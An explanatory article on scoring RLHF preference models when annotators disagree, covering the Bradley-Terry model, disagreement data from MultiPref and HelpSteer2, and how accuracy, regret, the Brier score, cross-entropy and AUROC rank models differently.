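# Scoring preference models when annotators disagree: accuracy, regret, the Brier score and calibration

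## What does a preference model predict, and how often do annotators disagree?

A preference model predicts which of two responses to a prompt people will prefer. Developers use these models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators first compare pairs of responses and record which one they prefer. A reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, then learns to predict those choices. Finally, the developers train the language model itself (the policy) to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

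For most of that last stage, no human reads the responses. The reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and the policy can learn the reward model's errors about the annotators' preferences. Developers therefore want to know how good a reward model is before they train against it. The usual score is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model picks the response that most annotators picked. Accuracy works well when annotators agree, but they often disagree.

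### From two scores to a probability

A reward model assigns a number r to one response at a time. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about a pair, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

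P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8 and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.45, or 0.69. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. In training, the developers adjust the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

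One natural way to interpret the 0.69 is as a share of people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference fraction of a pair, p, as the share of the whole annotator population that prefers the first response to the second, given the prompt. The model's predicted probability, p̂, is its estimate of p. Nobody observes p directly, since a dataset holds the votes of only a handful of people. Among the n annotators who did vote, the share that prefers the first response is p̄.

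*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats each annotator as a random draw from the population. If 70% of the population prefers the first response (p = 0.7), a random annotator picks it with probability 0.7. A single vote, recorded as 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, although it never equals 0.7.

Annotators' votes can be turned into soft or hard labels for training or testing a preference model. In one pair from MultiPref, a public dataset of human preferences, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Suppose that three of four annotators prefer the short response. Its soft label is the fraction who prefer it, 0.75. Its hard label is 1 if it is marked as the preferred response and 0 if it is not. The hard label may come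 from the majority, which makes it 1 here, or from a single vote, in which case it depends on which annotator the developers asked. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on social choice and AI, hard labels are more common, and majority or plurality voting is the standard way to produce them.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, such as the average of M binary votes. Checking whether the soft label is above or below 0.5 gives the majority label, but the majority label isn't enough to recover the soft label.

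Annotators often also report how strongly they prefer a response, but someone who finds the short answer "slightly better" hasn't said how many other people would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest defining the grades in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. Without such an instruction, any fraction inferred from a grade is a guess. Developers may also throw the grades away. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the pairs with weaker ones.

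Predictions, like labels, can be hard or soft. A hard prediction picks one response, and a soft prediction gives a probability, p̂. A Bradley-Terry reward model provides both. The response with the higher score is the hard prediction, and the difference between the two scores determines p̂. Two models that assign 0.69 and 0.99 to the same response make the same hard prediction, but the first predicts much more disagreement among people.

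### How often annotators split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations behind two datasets that had previously been released only with aggregated labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could choose either response or a tie and say whether their preference was significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the two directly. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the two ratings as the preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

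They then selected the pairs whose annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding those on which every annotator had recorded a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met these criteria. The share of pairs with any disagreement is higher, because the criteria exclude mild disagreements. Annotators had significant preferences on opposite sides for 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

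Zhang and colleagues also report quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. It is low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original *HelpSteer2* (2024) paper reports 0.706 for helpfulness, but only after its team had collected up to five annotations per response, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Some of the agreement in published preference data comes from this kind of filtering.

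Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Disagreement on a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What the annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which of two valid interpretations of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
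| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
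| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which manner of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Differences over safety and ways of refusing appear only in MultiPref, which draws some of its prompts from a collection meant to provoke harmful answers, so the mix of causes depends a good deal on the prompts. Assigning causes also takes judgement. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes reached a kappa of only 0.59 and 0.58. They also inferred the causes from the text of the responses, which is weaker evidence than asking the annotators.

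Halpern and colleagues summarise disagreement differently, by the average share of annotators who sided with the majority on a pair. They cover four datasets:

| Dataset | Who votes | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and domain experts | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human annotators | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | Ten reward models | 10 | 76% |
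| Reddit TL;DR | Human annotators | 7.56 | 84% |

Reddit TL;DR consists of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Most of them have only one vote, and Halpern and colleagues kept the 3,217 that have at least two. *PersonalLLM* (2024) has no human annotators. It simulates users with the scores of ten reward models that do well on a standard benchmark and were expected to differ over responses that are all of high quality. Its 76% therefore describes reward models and doesn't show how divided people are.

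The other averages also need care, because a majority share can't fall below one half, and with few votes chance alone pushes it well above that. If four annotators tossed fair coins, their average majority share would be 69%, and with three it would be 75%. HelpSteer2's average is in that range and MultiPref's is below it. But the kappas above show more agreement than chance in both datasets, so it's unlikely that the annotators agreed less often than coin tosses would. My best guess is that the averages are low because of how ties were handled.

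Halpern and colleagues say they exclude tied votes from MultiPref, but the fractions they list are all quarters, with no thirds, as one would expect if ties had stayed in the denominator. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie give a soft label of 0.625, compared with 0.67 if the tie is left out.

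### Error or division

Annotators may disagree because each gives a noisy judgment of the same underlying reward, in which case a dissenting vote is an error. It's also possible that the population is divided and the dissenters are correctly reporting their own preferences.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) traces the noise reading to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which infers a single "gold standard" label from several unreliable annotators. The best evidence for this reading in preference data comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper behind Reddit TL;DR. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion should not have removed so much disagreement if it came from lasting differences in taste, though people also give way to colleagues, and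 these colleagues shared an idea of what a good summary was. The most common label among three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, against 72% for one annotator. If annotators made independent errors at a constant rate, pooling three labels would have raised the match to 81%, so the gain was smaller than the simplest noise model predicts.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called their preference slight. If each person gave their usual answer 80% of the time, they would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes and that much inconsistency would disagree on about a third of pairs. Ten participants is a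 very small sample, but the result suggests that not every disagreement between annotators reflects a difference in values.

The table of causes above is the strongest evidence for the division reading. Someone who wants 53 words about necklaces and someone who wants 356 have not made a mistake, and more votes or better instructions won't make them agree. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, with over 75% influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The pairs with significant preferences on both sides also support this reading, because slips of attention seem more likely on close calls. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups, which could not happen if dissent were spread at random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*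 (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring such differences can bias the estimated reward.

The votes on one pair cannot show whether a split comes from error or real disagreement. If all annotators prefer the same response but each presses the wrong button 20% of the time, the votes split 80/20 on average. The average split is the same if annotators make no mistakes but 20% of them prefer the other response. Telling these cases apart takes further evidence, such as repeated questions to the same person or the same annotator's votes across many pairs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for preserving disagreement but acknowledges that separating it from annotation error remains a practical challenge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators answer without having any underlying preference, in which case there is no true reward to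 recover and no real division to represent.

The right target for scoring a preference model depends on whether annotators disagree because some are mistaken or because they want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A. If the other 40% are mistaken, the right answer is A, and the model should be compared with the majority label from enough votes. If they want something else, the right answer is 0.6, and a model that predicts 0.99 is badly wrong even though it also picks A. Halpern and colleagues take this second view and aim to reproduce the observed fractions. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree, which is a serious fault on the second view and a much milder one on the first.

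Even someone who believes in a single reward has a reason to keep the soft label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the noise depends on how close the two responses' scores are, so a 60/40 split implies a score difference of about 0.4 and a 95/5 split a difference of about 3. A majority label is the same for both splits, so it loses the size of the difference.

Real disagreement can also produce preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the formula requires that 90% prefer A to C, because the odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9 to 1). But if half the population ranks the responses A > B > C, a quarter ranks them B > C > A, and a quarter ranks them C > A > B, the first two shares are still 75% and only 50% prefer A to C. No set of scores reproduces all three shares, however many votes the developers collect.

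Some results also support treating disagreement as noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that verified, clearly specified preferences improved reward models on every benchmark it used, and that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models spurious cues such as text format. The paper also acknowledges that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal. Most datasets probably contain both noise and real differences in preference. In HelpSteer2, errors play a part in 24% of the diverging pairs and verbosity in 44%. It makes sense to correct dissenting annotators about a wrong proof, but not about the length of an answer.

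## What does accuracy against the majority label leave out?

Majority accuracy depends only on whether the model and most annotators pick the same response. It doesn't reflect the size of the majority or the model's confidence, and it requires a majority to exist.

### Close splits, confidence and ties

Accuracy against the majority label counts every mistake equally, regardless of the size of the majority. Suppose 100 annotators vote on each of two pairs, splitting 51/49 on one and 99/1 on the other. One model gets only the 51/49 pair wrong, and another gets only the 99/1 pair wrong. Both have a majority accuracy of 50%, but the first model's picks go against 52 of the 200 votes and the second model's go against 148. A model that sided with the majority both times would go against 50, so the mistake on the close pair adds 2 votes to that total and the mistake on the lopsided pair adds 98.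 Regret is a form of accuracy that weights each mistake by the majority's margin.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the distance between the two reward scores, so it can't detect overconfidence. Multiplying every reward by five, or transforming the rewards in any other way that keeps their order, leaves the model's choices the same but can change its predicted probabilities a great deal. In the earlier example, scores of 2.0 and 1.2 gave a probability of 0.69. Multiplying both scores by five raises it to 0.98, and halving them lowers it to 0.60. If 69% of people prefer the first response, only the original model predicts the right probability, but all three versions have the same accuracy.

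When four annotators split two against two, there is no majority label, so the test set's developers have to drop the pair, toss a coin or treat ties as a separate label. If the population is evenly divided, 37.5% of pairs will split this way, and even if 70% of people prefer the same response, 26% will. If the developers toss coins, no model's expected accuracy on these pairs can exceed 50%. If they drop the pairs, the test set loses those with the most divided votes. Close to an even split, the label also depends on how many annotators voted, because one more vote can change it.

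Annotators can also say that neither response is better. For 141 of the 500 MultiPref pairs in a test set that Zhang and colleagues used, most annotators chose a tie.

### How confident reward models are when people disagree

Zhang and colleagues used that test set and a similar one from HelpSteer2 to measure how strongly reward models favour one response when annotators disagree. They trained separate Bradley-Terry models for each dataset. For HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models to predict the annotators' 1-to-5 ratings by minimising the squared error. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters.

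They trained each kind of model twice, once on majority-vote labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate training example. They describe the test sets as 500 held-out pairs per dataset, but their HelpSteer2 results cover 576 pairs.

For the Bradley-Terry models, the table below gives the average probability that the model assigned to the response it preferred, which can't be lower than 0.5. For the regression models, it gives the average gap between the two predicted ratings. The figures come from the paper's preprint. "Agreed preference" means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "agreed tie" means that most annotators called the pair a tie. The last row covers only the diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

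| Test pairs | MultiPref: pairs | Bradley-Terry, aggregated | Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2: pairs | Bradley-Terry, aggregated | Bradley-Terry, all labels | Regression, aggregated | Regression, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 127 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 298 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Agreed tie | 141 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 117 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Diverging | 178 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 147 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
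| Diverging, significant on both sides | 74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 69 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on aggregated labels was about as confident on diverging pairs (0.80) as on pairs where annotators agreed (0.79). Its confidence on diverging pairs was too high, because each response in such a pair gets at least one of the four annotators' votes, so neither can get more than 75%.

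Training on all labels brought the average on diverging pairs down to 0.66, which is plausible for such pairs. If three of four annotators prefer A, the aggregated data has a single label for A, which pushes the prediction towards 1. The full data has three labels for A and one for B, and a model fits those best by predicting 0.75. But the average on agreed pairs fell almost as much, to 0.67. The model became less confident in general and didn't learn which pairs divide people.

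The results for HelpSteer2 are milder. Both kinds of model were a little less confident on diverging pairs than on agreed preferences, and the regression model's gap was 0.71 rather than 0.81. But its gap was 0.83 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, as large as on agreed preferences. There were only 69 such pairs, so small differences mean little.

All of the models were less confident on agreed ties. They seem to have learned to recognise when two responses are similar in quality, but not when they divide people. This makes sense for a model that gives each response a single reward score. If it has learned that the average annotator likes longer answers, it will score a 356-word answer clearly higher than a 53-word one, however many people want the short one.

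Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they had a language model judge pairs of responses, a common way to evaluate chatbots. The judge could declare a tie, but it named a winner on 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs, compared with 73.1% of pairs with an agreed preference. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

### Can a model tell which pairs divide people?

Accuracy doesn't measure this, so Zhang and colleagues added a second score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To compute it, they give each pair a number that should be higher when people are more likely to disagree. For a Bradley-Terry model, the number is higher the closer the predicted probability is to 0.5. They could then flag every pair above some threshold as diverging. A lower threshold catches more of the diverging pairs but also flags more pairs on which people agree.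 The curve plots the share of diverging pairs caught against the share of agreed pairs wrongly flagged, at every threshold.

The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher number than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two kinds of distributional reward model, which predict a spread of opinion instead of a single score. Their mean-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards. An annotator's label depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference. They trained the model so that the predicted shares of these labels matched the labels that annotators gave.

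Suppose the average difference is 0.2 in favour of A. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 83% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that 26% will significantly prefer A and 20% will significantly prefer B. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 0.2 predicts a 0.55 probability that A is preferred, so it can't distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who disagree.

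A classifier was also trained for HelpSteer2 to predict how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Disagreement is measured by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5.

The results below also include two existing reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, and a mean-variance model trained with an earlier method that ignores ties and the strength of preferences.

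| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.651 | 0.494 | | |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.638 | 0.400 | | |
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated | | | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | | | 0.675 | 0.481 |
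| Mean-variance, earlier method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, new method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | | | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Every model with a single reward score did slightly worse than random guessing at spotting disagreement. The new mean-variance model did better, but its accuracy was within 0.001 of the aggregated Bradley-Terry model's on both datasets, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

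Accuracy also reflected little of the effect of training on all labels. On MultiPref, training on all labels lowered the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence over the whole test set from 0.76 to 0.65. Its accuracy fell only from 0.663 to 0.648, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 500 pairs.

These accuracies look low partly because Zhang and colleagues compared each prediction with every annotator's label, not with the majority label. Even a model that always predicted the majority label would fail to match the dissenting labels, so the highest possible accuracy is the average share of annotators who chose the majority label, which is well below 100% in both datasets.

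The preprint reports a gain of 0.16 in AUROC over standard reward models. This is the mean-variance model's gain over the aggregated Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, and also the classifier's gain over the best single-score model on HelpSteer2. The mean-variance model gains less in other comparisons, with 0.09 on HelpSteer2 and 0.12 over Skywork on MultiPref. With an AUROC of 0.615, the model still ranks a diverging pair below an agreed one almost four times in ten, so it is a weak detector.

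AUROC doesn't detect overconfidence either, because it depends only on how the model ranks the pairs. Multiplying all of a Bradley-Terry model's rewards by five moves every probability away from 0.5 but leaves the pairs in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. A model could rank all the pairs correctly by how divisive they are and still predict 0.98 where the preference fraction is 0.69.

### When the aim is to reproduce the split

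Halpern and colleagues call accuracy "ill-suited" to their work. They want a group of reward functions whose votes match the preference fraction on each pair, so they report the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed preference fractions. They aren't trying to predict the choices of the majority or of particular annotators. Accuracy could measure how well a model predicts particular annotators' choices if the data recorded who cast each vote.

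They reject accuracy because an ideal single reward model can score 100% on it and still misstate how divided annotators are. This hypothetical model always picks the response that most annotators prefer. If its picks count as predictions of 0 or 1, it is off by 0.4 on every pair that splits 60/40, a squared error of 0.16. On a pair that splits 95/5, the squared error is only 0.0025. The model can reduce these errors only by stating probabilities between 0 and 1, which wouldn't improve its accuracy.

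This objection applies to models meant to reproduce the split among annotators. Halpern and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is a bad score for a model meant to find the majority's choice, and they acknowledge that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reproducing the split.

### The case for accuracy

Accuracy makes most sense for prompts with a correct answer, where the preference fraction is the wrong target. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a reward model benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly from tasks where a response can be right or wrong. They considered using human preference labels but decided against it, partly because such preferences are subjective.

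| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers decide which response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge accuracy separately and must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as not using the letter u |
| Math | 183 | A majority vote proposes the answer and the researchers check every item |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applies rubrics for when to comply or refuse |
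| Focus | 495 | The incorrect responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers check by hand which of many answers are correct |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores four responses, one of them correct, and gets credit for scoring that one highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the benchmark came out, the best model averaged 77.2 across the six domains. On precise instruction following, the best score was 55.3, and most of the leading models were close to 40. These models were making real mistakes, whereas a score of 66% against individual votes may be close to the best any model could do.

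The Ties domain tests for arbitrary preferences among correct answers, which ordinary accuracy would miss. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model should score them about equally. Malik and colleagues check that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and that the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. If red scores 5, green 3 and brown 2, the order is right, but the model fails the second check because red and green are further apart than green and brown. The checks don't detect general overconfidence, since multiplying all the rewards by five enlarges both gaps by the same factor.

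The safety prompts are harder to defend as tests of correctness because people disagree about when a model should refuse, as the MultiPref annotators did. Malik and colleagues tried to be conservative where users might disagree, but a safety score still measures agreement with their rubrics. Prompts that test factuality, math, precise instruction following and focus are more likely to have a correct answer, and they make up 70% of the total.

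Accuracy is also defensible when the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* uses both tasks that have verifiable answers and 16,038 human preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. LMArena relies on the large number of labels to reduce the effect of noise in each one. This can work well for comparing models even if many of the labels are wrong.

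Suppose that each label is wrong with probability e, and that a model picks the truly better response with probability a. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model matches the label with probability

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With 20% of labels wrong, models whose true accuracies are 90% and 80% score 74% and 68%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher, as it will whenever the error rate e is below one half. This result depends on the labels' errors being independent of the models' errors. If annotators and models both tend to favor confident but wrong answers, a model scores higher by sharing the annotators' mistakes, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

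Finally, some uses require only a choice of response. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system shows the one with the highest reward. Multiplying the rewards by five doesn't change which response wins, so overconfidence does no harm. If a system has to show everyone the same response, choosing the majority's favourite also disappoints the fewest people. Halpern and colleagues define their criterion by how reward functions order the responses, partly because they expect the order to strongly influence the resulting policies. Whether more accurate reward models produce better policies is an empirical question.

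Accuracy against the majority label counts every mistake equally, although a mistake on a 99/1 pair disappoints far more people than one on a 51/49 pair. Choosing the majority's favourite can also disappoint the same people repeatedly. If 60% of users want long answers and 40% want short ones, a system that follows a perfectly accurate reward model will always give everyone long answers.

Zhang and colleagues would keep hard choices, but they recommend that general evaluations with language-model judges use only examples on which people largely agree. To find divisive examples in WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts, they used their classifier to rank the prompts by predicted disagreement and read the top 50. For 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the complying response. For six others, a model asked the user to clarify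 an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five.

Removing such prompts would stop the benchmark from penalising a model for a reasonable policy on refusals or clarification, but the benchmark would then no longer test how models handle those prompts.

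## What does each combination of hard and soft labels and predictions measure?

Labels and predictions can each be hard or soft, so there are four ways to compare them. In an appendix on evaluation metrics, Halpern and colleagues name one score for each:

| | Hard prediction | Soft prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Accuracy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Soft label | Regret | Brier score |

Developers can compute all four scores for the same Bradley-Terry reward model. The formulas below are for a single pair, and a model's score is the average over all pairs in the test set. The hard label y is 1 if the first response is preferred and 0 if the second is.

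| Score | Formula for one pair | What it measures | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the pick matches y, otherwise 0 | How often the model picks the labelled response | Any p̂ on the label's side of 0.5 |
| Binary cross-entropy | −[y ln p̂ + (1 − y) ln(1 − p̂)] | How improbable the labels are under the model | 0 or 1 for majority labels, p for single votes |
| Regret | 0 if the pick is the majority's choice, otherwise the majority's margin | How many more annotators the pick disappoints than the majority's choice would | Any p̂ on the majority's side of 0.5 |
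| Brier score | (p̂ − p)² | How far the predicted probability is from the preference fraction | p̂ = p |

Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for the other three. Accuracy against majority labels and regret have the same best predictions, so they differ only in how they rank models that make mistakes.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled response. If the label is 1, a prediction of 0.95 gives a cross-entropy of 0.05, a prediction of 0.45 gives 0.80, and a prediction of 0.05 gives 3.0. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for reward models because minimising it maximises the probability of the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula.

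The Brier score is usually defined as the squared gap between a forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) points out that the formula also works for labels between 0 and 1. The score is lowest when the prediction equals the label. In practice, developers compute both regret and the Brier score with the observed fraction p̄ instead of p, which adds some noise.

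### Regret and disagreement with a random annotator

Halpern and colleagues write regret as

Regret = 1{p̂ > 0.5}(1 − p) + 1{p̂ ≤ 0.5}p − min(p, 1 − p)

where 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the first two terms can be above zero, and it gives the share of annotators who reject the model's pick. That share is 1 − p if the model picks the first response and p if it picks the second. The last term is the share who reject the majority's choice, which is the lowest share that any pick can achieve.

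Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the first response. If the model picks it, 10% disagree, and the regret is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If the model picks the second response, 90% disagree, and the regret is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In general, regret is zero when the model picks the response the majority prefers, and equals the majority's margin, |2p − 1|, when it doesn't. On an evenly split pair, either pick has zero regret. A prediction of exactly 0.5 is arbitrarily counted as a pick of the second response.

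Moving the last term to the other side gives

Disagreement with a random annotator = regret + min(p, 1 − p)

A model can reduce the first part by making better picks, but the second part depends only on how divided the annotators are. On a 60/40 pair, even the best pick disagrees with 40% of them.

Halpern and colleagues also use disagreement with a random annotator to find outliers, the reward functions in an ensemble that stray too far from the population's preferences. In one of their proofs they write this disagreement as |V − p|, where V is 1 if the reward function prefers the first response and 0 if it prefers the second, so it equals 1 − p when V is 1 and p when V is 0. They compare each function's disagreement with the lowest that any reward function can reach, because in a divided population even the best one will disagree with many people.

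That lowest disagreement can be higher than the average of min(p, 1 − p). Regret compares each pick with the best pick for that pair alone, and a model that gives each response a single score can't always make the best pick on every pair. Suppose a third of the population ranks three responses A > B > C, a third ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Any set of scores goes against at least one of these majorities, which gives a regret of 1/3 on that pair, so the average regret over the three pairs is at least 1/9. A preference model that takes both responses as input and doesn't score them separately could still reach zero regret.

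### Four pairs and three models

A small example shows how far the four scores can differ. Suppose a test set has four pairs, each listed with the majority's preferred response first, so every majority label is 1.

| Pair | Preference fraction p | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

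Model A always predicts the majority's choice but is far too confident on the two 60/40 pairs. Model B is never off by more than 0.15, but its predictions for those two pairs are on the wrong side of 0.5. Model C predicts the 60/40 pairs exactly but is badly wrong on the 90/10 pair. The table below also includes a model that predicts p exactly on every pair.

| Score | A | B | C | Exact model | Order of A, B and C, best first |
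|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority labels | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | A, C, B |
| Mean regret | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Brier score | 0.062 | 0.0125 | 0.063 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Cross-entropy on majority labels | 0.041 | 0.453 | 0.497 | 0.282 | A, B, C |

Accuracy, regret and the Brier score each rank the models differently. B makes two mistakes and C makes one, so C has the higher accuracy. But B's mistakes have a regret of 0.2 each and C's has a regret of 0.8, so C has twice B's regret. B has by far the best Brier score, because an error of 0.15 is small when squared, even if it leads to the wrong pick.

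A and C have almost the same Brier score for different reasons. A is off by 0.35 on two pairs, which adds 0.1225 each time, and C is off by 0.5 on one pair, which adds 0.25.

The exact model is perfect on accuracy, regret and the Brier score, but its cross-entropy against majority labels is 0.282, much worse than A's 0.041. When 60% of annotators prefer the first response, the majority label is 1. The exact model's prediction of 0.6 then has a cross-entropy of 0.51, compared with only 0.05 for A's prediction of 0.95. A developer who chose between the two models by this score would pick A, which is overconfident.

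### Majority labels and single votes

The exact model does badly because the hard labels in the example are majority labels. Hard labels can also be single votes, for which the best prediction is different, but the two-by-two table puts both kinds in one row.

Suppose that the label for a 60/40 pair is the vote of one random annotator. It is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so the expected cross-entropy is

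−[0.6 ln p̂ + 0.4 ln(1 − p̂)]

A prediction of 0.95 now has an average loss of 1.23, because 40% of the votes go to a response to which the model gave a probability of only 0.05. A prediction of 0.6 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.67. For a single label, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two reward scores is p̂ − y. Each vote for the first response therefore pushes the difference up in proportion to 1 − p̂, and each vote for the second pushes it down in proportion to p̂. The two balance when p̂ equals the share of votes for the first response. If every label is 1, nothing pushes the difference down, and the loss keeps falling as p̂ approaches 1.

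Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove more generally that, for any number of categories, the expected cross-entropy on a randomly drawn vote equals the cross-entropy on the full distribution of votes. The expected gradient is also the same, and drawing single votes only adds variance, which is greatest where annotators are most divided.

They also tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images that many people sorted into ten categories. They trained image classifiers on majority labels, on the full distribution of votes, and on one vote per image, redrawn for each pass through the data. The table gives averages over ten runs, with cross-entropy measured against the annotators' distribution on held-out images.

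| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.857 | 0.728 |
| One random vote, redrawn on each pass | 0.870 | 0.505 |
| Full distribution of votes | 0.869 | 0.510 |

Training on single votes worked as well as training on the full distribution. Training on majority labels lowered accuracy by about one percentage point but raised the cross-entropy by more than 40%.

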